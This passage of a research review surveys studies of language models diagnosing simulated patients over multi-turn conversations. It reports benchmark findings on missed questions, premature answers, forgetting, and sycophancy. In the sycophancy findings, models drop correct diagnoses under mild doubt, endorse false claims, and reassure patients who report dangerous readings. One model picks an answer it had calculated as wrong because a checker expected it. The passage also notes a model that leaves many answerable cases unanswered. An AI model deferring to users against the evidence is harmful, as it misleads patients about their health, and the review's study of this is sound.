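Both studies included some models that were old by the time the results appeared. The GPT-4 version that Johri and colleagues tested was more than a year old at publication. Mohamed and colleagues' study came out in September 2026 and included some models from early that year, such as Kimi K2.5, but the GPT-4o version it tested dated from August 2024. Models can improve on written cases without improving in conversation. Between two versions of Mistral 7B, accuracy on written cases with answer options rose by about 20 points, while accuracy in conversation without options fell from 8.0% to 6.6%.

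A different set of cases would show whether the pattern depends on exam questions. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) built a promising one, *MTDiag*, from 1.3 million synthetic cases, the records of 68,346 real emergency patients and 415 published case reports. They excluded people who came by ambulance or in extreme pain, to leave patients who might plausibly consult a chatbot. They also wrote the simulated patient's possible replies in advance, so it can't invent a symptom. But they left testing models to later work, so *MTDiag* can't yet confirm or contradict the pattern.

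*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for seven models on 1,000 NEJM cases. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient or request examinations and tests, up to a combined total of 50 times, and the software returns only results that the patient's real doctors recorded. In the comparison condition, the model receives the patient's whole script and every result at once.

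All seven models lost 25 to 37 points. Ravenda and colleagues then gave each model the conversations conducted by the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, with its final diagnosis removed.

| Model | Full case | Its own conversation | GLM 5.3 Flash's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
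| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Llama 4 Scout and Ministral 8B more than doubled their accuracy without any change to the models themselves, only because a better interviewer had asked the questions. GPT-6 Luna was the best diagnostician with the full case but only third when it had to ask. Together with the condensing experiment, this is good evidence that most of the loss comes from not collecting the right facts. (The transcripts included GLM's written readings of the medical images, so the other models inherited some of its interpretation as well as its questions.)

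Even with the best interviewer's conversations, the six other models scored 10 to 28 points lower than they did on the full case. The design accounts for some of the gap, because the full case includes results such as biopsies, which can come close to identifying the disease, and shows which tests the treating doctors thought worth doing. The NEJM cases are also public, some since 1992. A model trained on a case would recognise it more easily from the full text than from a one-line complaint, which would widen the gap. Johri and colleagues' 100 unpublished cases are some evidence that training exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, because models also scored higher on the written versions of those cases than on the conversations.

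The grading was more lenient than in the earlier studies because it counted naming the right type of disease as a success. GLM 5.3 Flash was right in 54.4% of its conversations by this standard and 36.6% by the strict one.

### When conversation helps

Some models are more accurate in conversation. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 333 cases written by clinicians. GPT-5.4 reached 80.2% accuracy in conversation, 12.9 points higher than on the written versions of the cases. GPT-5.4-mini gained 8.7 points and GPT-4o-mini 2.4.

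The difference comes from the written version, which was a snapshot of what a clinic knows at intake, such as the complaint, its duration, medicines and family history. In the conversation, the model could also order tests and read the results, so it could end up with more information than the written version had. In *MedRoundsQA* and *Hx2Dx*, the written version contained everything the model could find out, so a conversation could at best give the model the same information. Whether a model does worse in conversation therefore depends on what the researchers put in the written case. For a clinic choosing between a questionnaire and a model that asks questions, the comparison with an intake snapshot is more useful.

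Two models in the same study did far worse in conversation than on the written cases. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash from 64.2% to 18.0%. Poor questions can't be the whole reason, because DeepSeek-v4-pro asked about 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians had marked as essential, nearly as many as Claude Opus 5 (89.9%). The models had to use typed commands, with a limit of 32 steps, and record the diagnosis with a separate command. A model that handles such an interface badly could fail even after gathering all the facts it needs. In *Hx2Dx*, which used a different interface, the later DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the smallest loss of the seven models.

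The strongest models now diagnose these simulated patients well. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed the patient correctly in 90.7% of the *KlinikeBench* conversations. But it took every action the clinicians required, such as ordering particular tests, in only 44.1% of cases, and it met all of their criteria in 29.4%. A model can name the right disease from a typical story without checking for the dangerous alternative, and still get full credit for accuracy.

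## Answering too early and losing track of earlier information

Most of the accuracy that models lose in consultations is associated with a failure to ask for relevant facts. There are two competing explanations for the rest. One is that the model answers before it has the deciding evidence and then sticks to that answer. The other is that it loses track of earlier facts.

The two explanations predict different results when a model cannot answer until the end of the conversation. If answering too early causes the errors, the model should do as well as one that reads the written case. If losing track of earlier information causes them, the model should still do worse, and the gap should grow as the conversation gets longer.

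### Splitting an instruction across turns

Most later work builds on a non-medical experiment reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). It split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school arithmetic. A simulated user stated the overall aim first and then added at most one piece per turn. The experiment tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 conversations.

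In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model given all the facts at once works out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the melting is mentioned last, a model that answers as soon as it knows the speed and the target will say three hours, and will then have to correct that answer.

Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the score on the complete instruction. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list lowered scores by only about 5%, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. Results also became erratic, with good and bad runs of the same instruction differing by about 50 points out of 100. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points.

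The logs contain evidence for both explanations. In the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison probably overstates the harm of answering early, because an answer in the opening turn falls in the first fifth only if the conversation has at least five turns. The earliest group therefore contains more many-part instructions, which are harder anyway. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents at each turn, models neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn, 20% of their citations went to the newest documents and 8% to those from the second and third turns.

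Laban and colleagues also had the user repeat every piece of information in one final message. This raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway back to its 93.0 on the complete instructions. The model averaged 90.9 when it received the same list in a fresh conversation, so losing track of the facts does not seem to explain the whole loss. The obvious difference is that, after the restatement, the transcript still contained the model's own earlier replies.

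*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers replayed the user's messages from finished conversations but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm was concentrated in a few replies. Among 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than when the model received the complete instruction, 63.7% improved when the researchers replaced one particular reply, while most single replacements changed nothing. Some of this improvement was chance, because a failed conversation sometimes succeeds on a second run, but on the one model where they checked, the replacements helped more than plain reruns did.

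### The same evidence, with the question first or last

Fang, Chen and colleagues applied this design to medicine in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (April 2026), with a test called MINT. MINT uses 1,035 cases from five sets of exam-style questions. A language model split each case into an average of about nine pieces and labelled each piece by type, such as family history, physical examination or laboratory results. To check whether splitting had lost information, the researchers rejoined the pieces into one message, and accuracy fell by less than one point on average.

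Every model then received the same pieces in the same order. In one condition, the question and its answer options came first, and the model was told to wait until it had enough information. At each turn it could wait, answer or change its answer. In the other condition, the question came only after the last piece. No model had to ask for information, so MINT tests the timing of the answer without testing the choice of questions.

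The table gives results for six of the eleven models on the largest set, 600 licensing-exam cases. The three middle columns are from the condition where the question comes first.

| Model | Full case | First answer | Last answer | Never answered | Question asked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
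| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 86.0% |
| Med42 70B (medical) | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 78.3% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 67.9% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 57.0% |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers to the full case. When it received the facts over ten turns, its last answers were about as accurate as on the full case, and so were its answers when the question came at the end. When the researchers split the cases into exactly 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns instead, accuracy with the question last stayed between 93.8% and 96.5% on this set, with no steady decline. MINT's results don't support the idea that a strong model loses track of earlier facts in a conversation of this length.

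Weaker models show both problems. Med42 70B scored 7 points lower when the question came last than on the full case. Answering too early can't explain that drop, because the model had no question to answer until the end. When the question came first, its final answers scored another 11 points lower, even though it had seen all the same evidence by then, so its early answers hurt its later ones.

More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, a figure that appears to describe GPT-5-mini across the versions with 4 to 16 turns. In the 4-turn version, the second turn is already the halfway point. Med42 70B answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's largest reported gain from asking the question late, 62.6 points, comes from Med42 70B on a set of skin cases, so it mostly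 measures the difference between guessing and reading the case.

A model can also be too cautious. When the question came first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 21.7% of cases unanswered even after receiving every piece of the case, compared with 2.0% when the question came last. The accuracy figures exclude unanswered cases, so its 93.2% accuracy with the question first means it answered about 73% of all cases correctly.

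MINT may also understate how strongly models hold to an early answer. The models replied with only an action, an option and a confidence score, and were told not to explain their answers. In an ordinary chat, a model often writes several paragraphs supporting its guess, and these stay in the transcript. Laban and colleagues found that longer replies were associated with lower scores on five of their six tasks.

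### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues also tested what prompts a model to stop waiting and answer. They took the 249 cases with laboratory results from the largest set and moved the results to the second, fifth or tenth of ten turns, leaving everything else the same. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately in 75.0% of cases when the results came at the second turn, 13.9% when they came at the fifth and 8.3% when they came at the tenth.

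The effect was stronger in specialties where laboratory tests often settle the diagnosis, such as endocrinology. In those specialties, 88.0% of first answers came straight after early results, compared with 45.5% in others. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, 25 in the first group and 11 in the second, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The pattern may come from how doctors write up cases. Test results usually appear just before the diagnosis, so a model trained on such text would tend to produce a diagnosis after them. Answering then can also be reasonable, since a hormone level may be the deciding evidence.

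Moving the results later delayed the first answers but did not make them more accurate overall. GPT-5-mini's first answers were right in 76.8% of cases with early results, 77.6% with middle results and 77.1% with late ones. The paper recommends keeping such results for later turns, to prevent a drop of up to 23.3 points. That number matches the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers (69.1%) and its answers with the question last (92.4%). The results came last in both conditions, so the gap measures the benefit of asking the question late, not of moving the results.

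The average may combine opposite effects in different specialties. When the results came late instead of early, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's first answers rose from 55% to 91% in dermatology and from 60% to 80% in neurology, but fell from 86% to 81% in endocrinology and from 65% to 48% in obstetrics and gynaecology. Early blood tests could plausibly distract a model from a skin disease and help it with a hormonal one, but the dermatology and neurology groups seem to contain only about ten cases each.

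### When a first answer gets corrected

In MINT, the better models usually recovered from a wrong start. On the largest set, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The paper reports corrections at "up to" 10.6 times the rate of new errors, but 10.6 is the average of the ratios for the three commercial models, which range from 4.7 to 23.2. The average excludes sets on which a model never abandoned a right answer, because the ratio would require dividing by zero.

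Small models did not share this ability. Qwen2.5 3B changed right answers to wrong ones in 16.0% of cases and wrong answers to right ones in 9.6%. Nobody in MINT disputed the models' answers. The next section covers what happens to a right answer when a user does.

The corrections also depended on the study's design, which supplied the remaining evidence whatever the model had already answered. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) removed that guarantee. The study gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan. In each round, a model had to request information one item at a time before committing to an answer.

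In this study, early mistakes tended to last. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) remained that way in the third round. The models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, so they often missed the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that requested more information were more accurate overall (r = 0.69).

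The marking partly explains why early errors persisted. The third round required an exact molecular subtype, so a model could keep the right disease and still lose marks, and about half of the correct first-round diagnoses were later marked wrong for this reason. Models also differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early errors and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14. Still, the contrast with MINT is consistent with a wrong first answer doing little harm while new evidence keeps arriving and a lot of harm when the model stops looking for it.

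### One invented patient, interviewed twice

Suppose that the 34-year-old woman from the start of this report is tired and low this time because of an underactive thyroid. Two interviewers start with the same complaint. One diagnoses depression at once, and the other keeps its differential diagnosis open.

| Turn | Interviewer that answers early | Interviewer that keeps its list open |
|---|---|---|
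| 1 | Hears the complaint and says that it sounds like depression | Hears the complaint and names no cause |
| 2 | Asks about sleep and learns that she sleeps ten hours | Asks about sleep and learns the same |
| 3 | Asks about concentration; she is forgetful at work | Asks what else has changed in her body; she has gained weight while eating less |
| 4 | Asks about hobbies; she has dropped them | Asks whether she feels the cold; she wears a coat indoors |
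| 5 | Asks about weight; she has gained some | Asks about her periods; they have become heavier |
| 6 | Diagnoses depression and suggests therapy | Orders a thyroid blood test and goes on to ask about her mood and safety |

The first interviewer's questions follow from its opening guess. Sleep, concentration, interest and weight are all on the DSM-5 list for depression. Her answers all fit depression, but they fit an underactive thyroid nearly as well, so they do little to distinguish the two.

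In a made-up example, depression starts out four times as likely as an underactive thyroid, and each of the four answers is 1.1 times as common with depression as with an underactive thyroid. If the answers are independent, together they raise the odds of depression only from 4 to 1 to about 5.9 to 1. If feeling the cold is four times as common with an underactive thyroid as with depression, a single "yes" to that question lowers the odds from 4 to 1 to even, which is reason enough for a blood test.

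The first interviewer has not invented or forgotten anything, and its transcript looks thorough. But in a consultation, the detail about the coat indoors comes up only if someone asks. In MINT, it would have appeared in a later turn anyway, and a good model would probably have changed its answer.

The second interviewer also has diagnoses in mind. It asks about the cold because it suspects a thyroid problem. An interviewer with no hypotheses would ask general questions, like the model in the previous section that spent 20 turns on a confused smoker and never followed up his low sodium. A model therefore needs to use its list of possible diagnoses to choose questions while holding back its conclusion.

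### Accuracy and memory as dialogues lengthen

If the second account is right, the effect should be clearest in longer conversations. *MedKGEval* (Yu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients using a database that links diseases to symptoms and drugs. The patient reveals one or two symptoms per turn until the model gives a diagnosis or the symptoms run out. In the Chinese dialogues, scores for both diagnosis and history-taking tended to fall as the number of turns rose.

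This is weak evidence of forgetting because the model determines when the dialogue ends. It will tend to finish easy cases quickly, so the long dialogues probably contain the harder ones. The dialogues were also fairly short. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.78 turns in Chinese and 1.11 in English, so in English it usually gave a diagnosis after the patient's first message. Its history-taking score was 0.69 in Chinese and 0.28 in English. A fairer comparison is between each model's multi-turn and single-turn scores. In Chinese, all eight models diagnosed less well over several turns than in a single turn, but in English three of them did better over several turns.

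Models also score lower on follow-up questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on a later one, and GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped at the second question and then levelled off. They should have kept falling if the models were steadily losing earlier information, so the single drop fits better with follow-up questions being harder, perhaps because they are more specific to the patient.

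Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested memory more directly in *MedMT-Bench*. Their 400 medical dialogues average 22 rounds, with a maximum of 52, and test the model in the final round. In one dialogue, the user asks about several people's symptoms and then wants advice about one of them, and the model mixes up the patients. In another, a symptom count in the last message contradicts an earlier one, and the model should ask which is correct.

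GPT-5 did best, passing 59.75% of the items overall and 63% of those on long-context memory. GPT-4o passed 34% of the memory items. The models' average scores declined between turns 10 and 35 on each of four kinds of problem that depend on earlier turns, such as handling contradictions and retrieving a detail.

This is the best evidence here that models lose track of information in long medical dialogues, but it has limits. Yang and colleagues kept questions that several models had failed, so 59.75% doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 forgets something in ordinary use. The longer dialogues also contain different questions from the shorter ones, so length may not be the only cause of the decline. The items test memory and instruction following, so a model could fail one without getting any diagnosis wrong.

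### Many sessions with the same patient

Psychiatric care in particular can run to dozens of appointments, and a period of sleepless energy that a patient mentions in one may determine the diagnosis months later. *MedLoCoMo* (Zhang, Wang and Ding, 2026) comes closest to this situation. The researchers took the hospital records of 100 patients with many admissions and had a language model turn each admission into a conversation between doctor and patient. The resulting dataset averages about 30 admissions and 1,670 turns per patient.

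When the answer lay within one admission, GPT-5.1 answered 88.4% of questions correctly. When it had to combine several admissions, for example to describe how a condition had progressed or how often something had happened, it answered 39.9% correctly. The histories averaged about 75,000 tokens and the model's context window holds 400,000, so lack of space can't explain the drop. Counting and comparing events is harder than looking up a single fact, though, so some of the gap would probably remain even with perfect recall. GPT-5.1 was much better at recognising unanswerable questions about several admissions, identifying 91.4% of them.

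*MedLoCoMo* tests whether a model can answer short questions about a long, finished history. The model doesn't interview anyone, so the results can't show whether it would use information from the first session to choose better questions in the fifth, or revise a diagnosis when a later session contradicts it. The conversations are also synthetic and lack the gaps and changes in real patients' accounts from one visit to the next.

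### Which remedies have support

**Asking the question late** has the strongest evidence. In MINT, answers to a question asked last were on average 20 points more accurate than first answers to a question asked at the start. GPT-5-mini's last answer is equally accurate either way, so for that model, asking late helps by preventing a clinician or patient from acting on its first answer. For weaker models, asking late also makes the final answer more accurate. Fang and colleagues describe their procedure as a way to analyse models and say that it is not realistic for deployment. In a real consultation, nothing marks the last piece of evidence. Software could come close by having one component take the history and another give the diagnosis only after the interview has ended, as Ozgun and colleagues' system does.

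Telling a model to be careful works less well. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 exam questions, and five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. Prompts that stressed safety reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) reports a similar result for psychiatric cases revealed step by step. Diagnoses made once there was enough information were more accurate than premature ones, but prompts that allowed the model to abstain did little to restore the accuracy it had with full information.

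**Holding back striking results** has little support, since it delayed first answers without improving them overall. It could also endanger patients. A blood sodium of 110 needs immediate action, and a system that withheld it until the tenth turn to prevent an early answer would delay that action.

**Keeping notes** helps somewhat. Restating all the facts recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss in Laban and colleagues' experiment, and condensing the conversation recovered about a fifth of GPT-4's loss in the CRAFT-MD consultations. Over many admissions, an external memory that stores facts as the conversation proceeds raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 27B on answerable questions from 33.9% to 42.6%, but a plain keyword search of the history did almost as well, at 41.3%.

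How the software uses the notes probably matters as much as having them. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary. Clinical software could similarly record what the patient said, leave out the model's provisional diagnosis, and give only these notes to a fresh model call. A psychiatric interviewer described in a later section keeps notes during the interview. But if a model writes an invented finding into such notes, the fresh call will take it for something the patient said.

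## Giving up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one

Nobody disputed the models' answers in MINT, but patients often do. A patient told they have a tension headache may reply that a cousin had the same pain and it turned out to be a tumour. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy, can make it abandon a correct diagnosis or a correct refusal to choose one.

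### One new option per turn

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 17 models with a method they call "stick-or-switch". Fifteen were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which the team used in January 2026. The questions came from MedQA (American licensing exams), MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and the Clinical Challenges in *JAMA*'s specialist journals (real cases in dermatology, ophthalmology and psychiatry).

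Each conversation opens with a question and two options, one correct and one wrong. For the tired woman with the underactive thyroid, these might be hypothyroidism and depression. If the model picks hypothyroidism, the next message offers anaemia and asks the model to stick or switch. If it sticks, the following message might offer bipolar disorder. The conversation ends when the model picks a wrong option or when no wrong options remain, a limit reached after four turns on MedQA and three on the other sets.

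The survival rate is the share of questions on which the model chose the correct option at every turn so far:

*C*(*T*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Πₜ [*ŷ*ᵢₜ = *y*ᵢ]

Here *n* is the number of questions, the sum runs over the questions, and the product runs over turns 1 to *T*. The bracket equals 1 if the model's choice *ŷ* at that turn is the right option *y*, and 0 otherwise. One wrong choice makes the product 0, so a model that switches to a wrong answer gets no credit for that question even if it later switches back.

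Small losses at each turn compound. A model that keeps the right answer 90% of the time at each turn will still have it after four turns about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). To still have it 90% of the time after four turns, the model would need to keep it 97.4% of the time at each turn.

Guo and colleagues compared survival with the same model's accuracy when it saw all the options at once, and named the shortfall the "conversation tax". It appeared in 14 of the 17 models on MedQA, 14 on the *JAMA* cases and 16 on MedMCQA. The average loss was 14 to 17 points, depending on the set. Six models show the range on the *JAMA* cases:

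| Model | All options at once | Kept the correct answer | Kept an abstention | Switched to a correct option | Switched to a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% | 92.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% | 94.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% | 93.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.3% | 60.2% | 19.2% | 88.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
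| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.7% | 50.3% | 33.2% | 50.7% | 41.1% |

Three Qwen3 models account for much of the average loss. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions finished at about 13% on the two sets with three turns and about 6% on MedQA, close to the 12.5% and 6.25% expected from tossing a coin at every turn. These models answered 54% to 70% of the questions correctly when they saw all the options, so the format itself probably caused the failure. They weren't deferring to the user, since a deferential model would switch more than half the time. Without these three, the average loss falls to between 7 and 10 points.

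The measure also penalises guessing. A model that guesses gets 25% on a question with four options but gets three two-way choices all right only 12.5% of the time. Some of the tax therefore comes from uncertainty and would appear even if the user had no influence on the model. But a model that ranked the options consistently would score the same in both formats, so GPT-4o's loss of 17 points and Llama's loss of 29 show that their rankings shifted as new options appeared.

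### When the right answer is "none of these"

In a second version, Guo and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the Above", so the model had to abstain from the start and keep abstaining. GPT-5.2 kept a correct answer through all three turns in 76.2% of the *JAMA* cases but kept abstaining in only 49.0%.

The paper reports that GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points for correct answers and 29.5 points for abstentions. The second figure is probably too large, because it is the drop to 49.0% from 78.5%, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, where the right option was available. A like-for-like baseline would be lower, since Guo and colleagues report that models are worse at abstaining than at answering even when they get all the information at once.

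Switching away from "none of the above" is also a different kind of mistake from abandoning a correct diagnosis. A model that has chosen hypothyroidism contradicts itself if it then accepts anaemia, but one that has only rejected depression can accept anaemia without contradiction, so it has to judge each new suggestion from scratch. Models did worst in this second case, which is closer to a worried patient offering one guess after another. They showed a similar weakness within a single message on Handler and colleagues' exam questions with the correct option removed, described earlier.

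Guo and colleagues ran a two-turn test of whether models switch answers for good reasons. After a model correctly abstained, the second message suggested either the right diagnosis or another wrong one. An ideal model would accept the right diagnosis and reject the wrong one. Qwen3 32B accepted both 47.2% of the time, which they call blind switching.

GPT-4o accepted nearly every correct suggestion but also 53% of the wrong ones, so its agreement is weak evidence that a suggestion is correct. Dividing the two rates gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If a patient's guess has a 20% chance of being right, GPT-4o's agreement raises that chance to 31%. GPT-5.2's ratio on the same cases is 4.6, so its agreement raises the chance to 54%. On MedQA, where GPT-5.2 accepted only 4.2% of wrong suggestions, its ratio is about 22.

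### Training toward approval

Guo and colleagues attribute the tax to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement.

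This is plausible, but stick-or-switch barely tests it. All 17 models had already been trained to follow instructions, so there was no earlier version to compare them with. The follow-up message, "Consider this alternative option", expresses no opinion and could come from an examiner, and the prompt includes worked examples of how to format the answer. A patient would give reasons, sound worried and seldom raise exactly one new disease per message. In this test, a model might switch because it took the new option as a hint, or because it was already unsure of its first answer.

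Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, came closer to a direct test. They rewrote 1,391 cases in the patient's own voice and asked nine models for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then pushed back three times without adding new symptoms. Most versions of the patient insisted on a particular explanation, which could be a close alternative, an unrelated disease, the wrong organ or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome". Two control versions named no diagnosis and instead asked a neutral question or expressed mild doubt.

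Mild doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, while the neutral question changed it least often for most models. High confidence only partly prevented these changes. After mild doubt, models dropped diagnoses they had given the top confidence rating in 26.7% (MedGemma 27B) to 93.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) of conversations.

Models therefore react to an objection even when it contains no medical information, as the approval explanation predicts. Ordinary training text could also teach this habit, because people asked "are you sure?" in written conversations have often made a mistake. Separating the two causes would require comparing the same model before and after feedback training. The closest comparison in this study is between MedGemma 27B, which has medical training, and Gemma 3 27B, which shares its base model. When the user suggested a close but wrong alternative,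 MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations and Gemma 3 did so in 79.2%.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 500 consumer health questions in 1.2 million trials. Models endorsed a false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question and in 6.99% when it challenged a correct answer they had already given. The researchers also examined the written reasoning of two models. When more than 40% of that reasoning concerned the model's own earlier answer, the model gave in about 77% of the time. The earlier answer may give the model one more thing to doubt, or a model already inclined to concede may write more self-criticism. Ping and colleagues don't claim to have shown which comes first.

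### Follow-ups that give a reason

Guo and colleagues' follow-up message gave the model no reason to switch, but the messages in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did. Its test, MedQA-Followup, has a model answer each of 1,273 licensing-exam questions and then sends one of three kinds of message. Some ask the model to check its work. Others attribute a wrong answer to somebody, for example "A senior clinician believes the correct choice is" followed by a letter. The rest supply misleading background. Each figure after the first column averages several wordings of the message.

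| Model (2025 versions) | First answer | After a request to re-check | After a wrong suggestion | After misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 50.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 56.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 40.0% |

The worst result was Claude Sonnet 4's fall to 13.5% accuracy, after a message that began "I found this relevant information". When the same background came with a gentler question, "Does this change your answer?", its accuracy was 29.9%. Part of its weakness was a reaction to being questioned at all, since an instruction to remove any unsupported assumptions, which suggested no wrong answer, cut its accuracy to 69.6%. Its accuracy averaged 89.3% when similar wrong suggestions appeared in the original question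 instead of a later message.

In one example, MedGemma 27B was asked what share of the people infected in a hepatitis outbreak had died, and it correctly calculated 4%. It was then told that an answer checker expected 25%, "though it can be wrong". The model calculated 4% again but chose 25%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the error.

The misleading background is harder to dismiss than a false claim. GPT-4.1 wrote each of the most damaging passages to support the second most likely option, with instructions to be medically accurate and not to contradict the right answer. The passages were one-sided, and a model had to detect that they didn't settle the question. This appears to conflict with Ping and colleagues, who found that made-up sources made a late challenge less effective. Models gave in 8.69% of the time with no source and 5.67% with several. The difference may be that an implausible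 citation gives a model a reason to reject the challenge that an accurate paragraph doesn't.

### Repeated pressure

The 66% calculation assumes that every turn does the same damage. When users keep pushing, most of the damage seems to come early. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial models with four increasingly sceptical replies and tracked the share of original answers, right or wrong, that each model kept. On open-ended diagnostic cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 44.1% after the first reply, 25.6% after the second, 19.1% after the third and 16.1% after the fourth. It gave up more than half of its diagnoses at the first reply but only about a sixth of the remainder at the last, presumably because it held the surviving ones more firmly. Manczak and colleagues also found that 85% of their combined challenges did less harm than the sum of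 the separate effects.

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 91.9% of its diagnoses through all four replies. The Claude models ran without extended thinking and with a limit of 300 tokens per reply, which may have hurt their performance.

The answer format had a large effect. GPT-5 kept 83.3% of its open-ended diagnoses but only 17.4% of its answers to research questions that allowed just "yes", "no" or "maybe". A fixed list of options leaves a model little room to qualify or defend its position. Multiple-choice tests such as stick-or-switch may therefore exaggerate how readily most of the ten models would abandon a diagnosis in ordinary conversation.

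On those research questions, GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as user pressure overriding the model's sense of what is true. Part of the difference may instead arise because the models tended to keep "maybe" answers, which are hard to argue against and probably wrong more often than right.

### Patients who contradict themselves or misreport

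All the users so far followed a script designed to make the model change its answer. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, looked for difficult moments in existing English and Chinese consultations, some real and some role-played. In their 692 dialogues, patients contradict themselves, state something medically false, diagnose themselves or resist care. The model writes the doctor's next reply and fails if, for example, it relies on one of two contradictory statements without asking which is right.

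Failures were much rarer here. With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-5 failed on 3 of the 692 dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14, GPT-4 on 30 and Llama 3.1 8B on 95. The judge's labels matched human review only about 78% of the time, so differences of a few cases mean little. Even so, rates of 0.4% to 14% are far from the collapses in MedQA-Followup, and the patients in these dialogues were not trying to change the model's answer through repeated pressure.

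Contradictions were the most common problem. In one consultation, a doctor asks whether a baby has started any new foods, and the parent replies that they added a little millet porridge but have not added any foods. A doctor would ask again, but the models often picked one version and carried on.

Li and colleagues also edited 50 dialogues so that the patient reported a dangerous or impossible measurement as if it were normal. They took the idea from a real transcript in which a patient with diabetes says it is under control but reports a blood sugar of 800, several times the normal level. Llama 3.3 70B let 35 of the 50 values pass, GPT-4 let 31 pass, Claude Sonnet 4.5 let 9 pass and Gemini 2.5 Flash let 2 pass. The models usually reassured the patient or changed the subject. They rarely misread the number, which suggests that the patient's confident description influenced them more than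 the number did.

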